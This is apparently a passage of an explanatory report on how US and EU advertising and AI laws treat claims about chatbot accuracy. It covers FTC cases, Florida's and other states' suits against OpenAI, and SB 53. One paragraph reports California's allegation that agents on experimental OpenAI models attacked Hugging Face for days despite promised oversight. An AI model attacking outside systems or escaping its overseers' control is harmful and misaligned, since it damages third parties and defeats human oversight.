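Chatbots are hard to classify, and the two Italian regulators disagreed about DeepSeek. AGCOM argued that it was in effect a search engine, which would bring it under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law that AGCOM enforces. The competition authority disagreed, and asked both Google and DeepSeek "Hi, how are you?" in Italian. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek said it was well and asked how the user was. The regulators' disagreement makes Steven Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine seem more forgivable.

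### How American law judges an advertisement

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement creates, so a literally true advertisement can still be deceptive. A company also can't correct a misleading headline by contradicting it in fine print. Most states have similar laws.

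This standard is easier to meet than the four-step test for whether a claim misled people, because a regulator has to show that the claim was likely to mislead but doesn't have to find anyone who believed it and acted on it.

An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a company advertises 98% accuracy without having tested its product, it breaks this rule even if a later test confirms the figure.

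Puffery is the main exception. Advertisers need no evidence for it because the law treats it as praise that no reasonable buyer would take as fact. For example, Pizza Hut challenged Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." under a law that lets companies sue competitors for false advertising. An appeals court ruled in 2000 that the slogan was puffery by itself, but became a factual claim when Papa John's used it alongside ads comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

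An accuracy rate is the easiest kind of AI claim to challenge. Buyers will take "98% accurate" to mean that the product is right about 98 times in 100 on their kind of task, and a regulator can ask for the test results. The figure is also material, since people buy such a product for its accuracy.

"A legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything" is harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that nobody takes such a sweeping statement literally, and "in anything" does sound like a slogan. But the word "legitimate" weakens that defence, and OpenAI's published test results might turn the phrase into a factual claim, just as comparisons of sauce and dough did with Papa John's slogan. OpenAI would then need evidence from many fields to support it.

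The claim "We are now in the AGI era" would be the hardest to challenge. The regulator would first have to establish what reasonable people understood by it, and they may have understood different things or nothing definite. Without an agreed meaning, the regulator couldn't determine what evidence OpenAI should have had for the claim. Brockman also said it at a press briefing and presented it as his own feeling, so OpenAI could argue that it wasn't advertising.

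The law therefore gives companies some reason to prefer vague claims. A survey could make such a claim easier to challenge by showing how people understand it. If most people who heard "AGI era" took it to mean that ChatGPT now makes no more mistakes than a professional, a regulator could test whether that is true.

### Four claims that regulators challenged

The cases that regulators have brought mostly concern narrower claims from smaller companies.

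| Company | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies | Severe hallucinations in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases | Settled with Texas in September 2024, no fine |
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | FTC order final in February 2025, $193,000 payment |
| Workado | Detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | FTC order final in August 2025, no fine |
| Tesla | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | California ruled against both names in December 2025 |

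Pieces sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and it advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. Texas's attorney general considered that figure probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied. To be 95% confident that the true rate was that low, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a hallucination rate, it must explain what the rate means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check it.

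Workado's mistake was closer to the problem with benchmarks. The FTC said the company's detector was trained mainly on academic writing and was right only 53% of the time in independent tests on general text, which is barely better than chance. Workado sold the detector for checking writing other than academic work too, though students' essays may have been a fair test of it.

The DoNotPay case is more relevant to Altman's claim because the company's phrase "robot lawyer" compares a product to a professional without giving a figure. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service that drafted legal documents. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The order bars DoNotPay from claiming that the service does so unless it has adequate evidence.

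The FTC evidently didn't regard "robot lawyer" as mere puffery. But DoNotPay settled without admitting liability, so no court tested the FTC's view, and the company had also made more specific promises about valid legal documents. The FTC has challenged AI claims of this kind under both President Biden, when it began the DoNotPay case, and President Trump, when it brought the case against Workado.

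The Tesla case shows that a name can be misleading too. An administrative judge found "Full Self-Driving Capability" false and "Autopilot" ambiguous but misleading, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the ruling. In February 2026 the department said Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and it dropped a planned 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales licence. Tesla sued to overturn the finding.

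Tesla had long told drivers to stay alert, but the department argued when it brought the case that a company can't cure a misleading name with a disclaimer that contradicts it. If courts accepted the same argument for chatbots, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would not excuse an exaggerated description of ChatGPT. But the Tesla ruling rests on a California law about selling vehicles, and experiments on driver-assistance language don't show what chatbot users would infer from a word such as "expert".

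Pieces got into trouble over a figure it chose to publish, so other companies might decide it is safer to publish nothing. But Texas let Pieces keep advertising an error rate as long as it explained the rate or had it independently checked. A company that measures its errors carefully and describes the test faces much less legal risk.

### What Florida says about ChatGPT

State attorneys general have since acted against OpenAI, the largest chatbot company. Florida sued the company and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states was also investigating the company. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously.

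Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns safety issues, including suicides, a mass shooting and harm to children. But Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks, while knowing that it often gives inaccurate information.

As evidence, Florida cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and others that show it handling coding, pricing and staff problems for a family tamale business. It also quotes OpenAI's July 2025 announcement of an agent that could update spreadsheets and book dinner parties, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida complains that the advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

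Florida's legal challenge directly targets the kind of claim that critics object to, but some of its evidence is weak. Florida says that AI chatbots get about 45% of questions about world events wrong or misrepresent the news. That figure comes from a study by European broadcasters that counted every answer with a significant problem, including poor sourcing. About 20% of answers had major accuracy problems.

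Florida also cites Bean and colleagues' medical trial as showing that the AI misdiagnosed people as often as they would have misdiagnosed themselves. But the models in that trial usually named a relevant condition when tested alone, and did poorly only when people used them. The poor results with users are still a good reason not to advertise a chatbot for managing one's health, but they don't show that the model can't diagnose.

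Florida's larger difficulty is the word "capable". ChatGPT has updated spreadsheets and written computer code, so OpenAI can say that the advertisements are true. Florida would have to persuade a court that reasonable viewers expect ChatGPT to do these things reliably, which they probably do, and that it does them unreliably. Unreliability will become harder to prove as the models improve, though a court should judge each advertisement by the product on sale at the time.

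OpenAI could also cite the notice under the text box. Florida might answer that the notice comes too late. American law generally supports that answer, because correcting a deceptive claim before customers pay doesn't excuse a company for using it to attract them.

OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the state's claim about children's privacy depended on federal law, and Florida asked to have it sent back. The judge had not ruled by 21 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reported that Florida asked a state court on 28 September to restrict ChatGPT immediately, which suggests that the case had returned to the state courts. No court is known to have ruled on whether the "experts in your pocket" claim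 was deceptive.

### The later suits

Eight more states sued in October. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the group includes Iowa, Arizona and Montana, and that the states allege ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable people to harmful conversations. They are suing under their consumer protection laws, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). The allegation about medical advice concerns accuracy as well as safety, since a wrong answer about medicines can be dangerous.

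Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. This addresses the allegations about children, but not the charge that OpenAI exaggerated what ChatGPT can do for adults.

California followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The case centres on a July incident in which agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of tests of such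 models.

Florida calls OpenAI's ChatGPT "shockingly unreliable", while California stresses how good the company's experimental models are at finding security flaws and breaking into networks. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the systems' abilities are uneven and the two states are discussing different models. But if OpenAI lost both cases, it would have overstated ChatGPT's reliability to consumers and its control over its models to everyone else.

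### Laws about catastrophes

Three states now require the largest AI developers to publish information about risk, but these laws were written to address disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When developers release a major new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions on them, but they don't have to publish how often the model gives wrong answers.

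SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It has no similar rule for statements about what a model can do, which remain subject to ordinary advertising law. A company could break SB 53 by understating the risk that its model helps someone make a weapon, but not by exaggerating how well the model reads a lease.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have a similar purpose, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of whether developers follow their safety plans. The audits will not check whether chatbots give correct answers.

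Another California law, AB 489, comes closer to regulating the word "expert". Since January 2026 it has barred AI companies from using terms that falsely imply an AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional. A chatbot advertised as a "doctor" could break this law, but "Ph.D-level expert" would probably be allowed because a doctorate is not a licence.

### What Europe requires

EU consumer law covers everyday accuracy more directly, as the Italian cases showed. Italy's rules are based on a directive that applies throughout the EU, so authorities in other member countries could use the same theory. They can also require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims. But the directive also has an exception for puffery, or "exaggerated statements or statements which are not meant to be taken literally", so the phrase "AGI era" might be as hard to challenge in Italy as in the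 United States.

BDK Advokati's lawyers concluded that the EU's AI Act would not have obliged DeepSeek or ScaleUp to tell users about hallucinations. Since August 2026, the Act has required companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers of general-purpose models must also describe their models' capabilities and limitations to other companies that build products with them, but not to the public.

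The act does require makers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to state the systems' level of accuracy in the instructions. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay most of them until as late as December 2027. Once they apply, an employer who buys software to sort job applications will be entitled to know how accurate it is, but the requirement won't extend to a tenant who asks a general chatbot about her lease.
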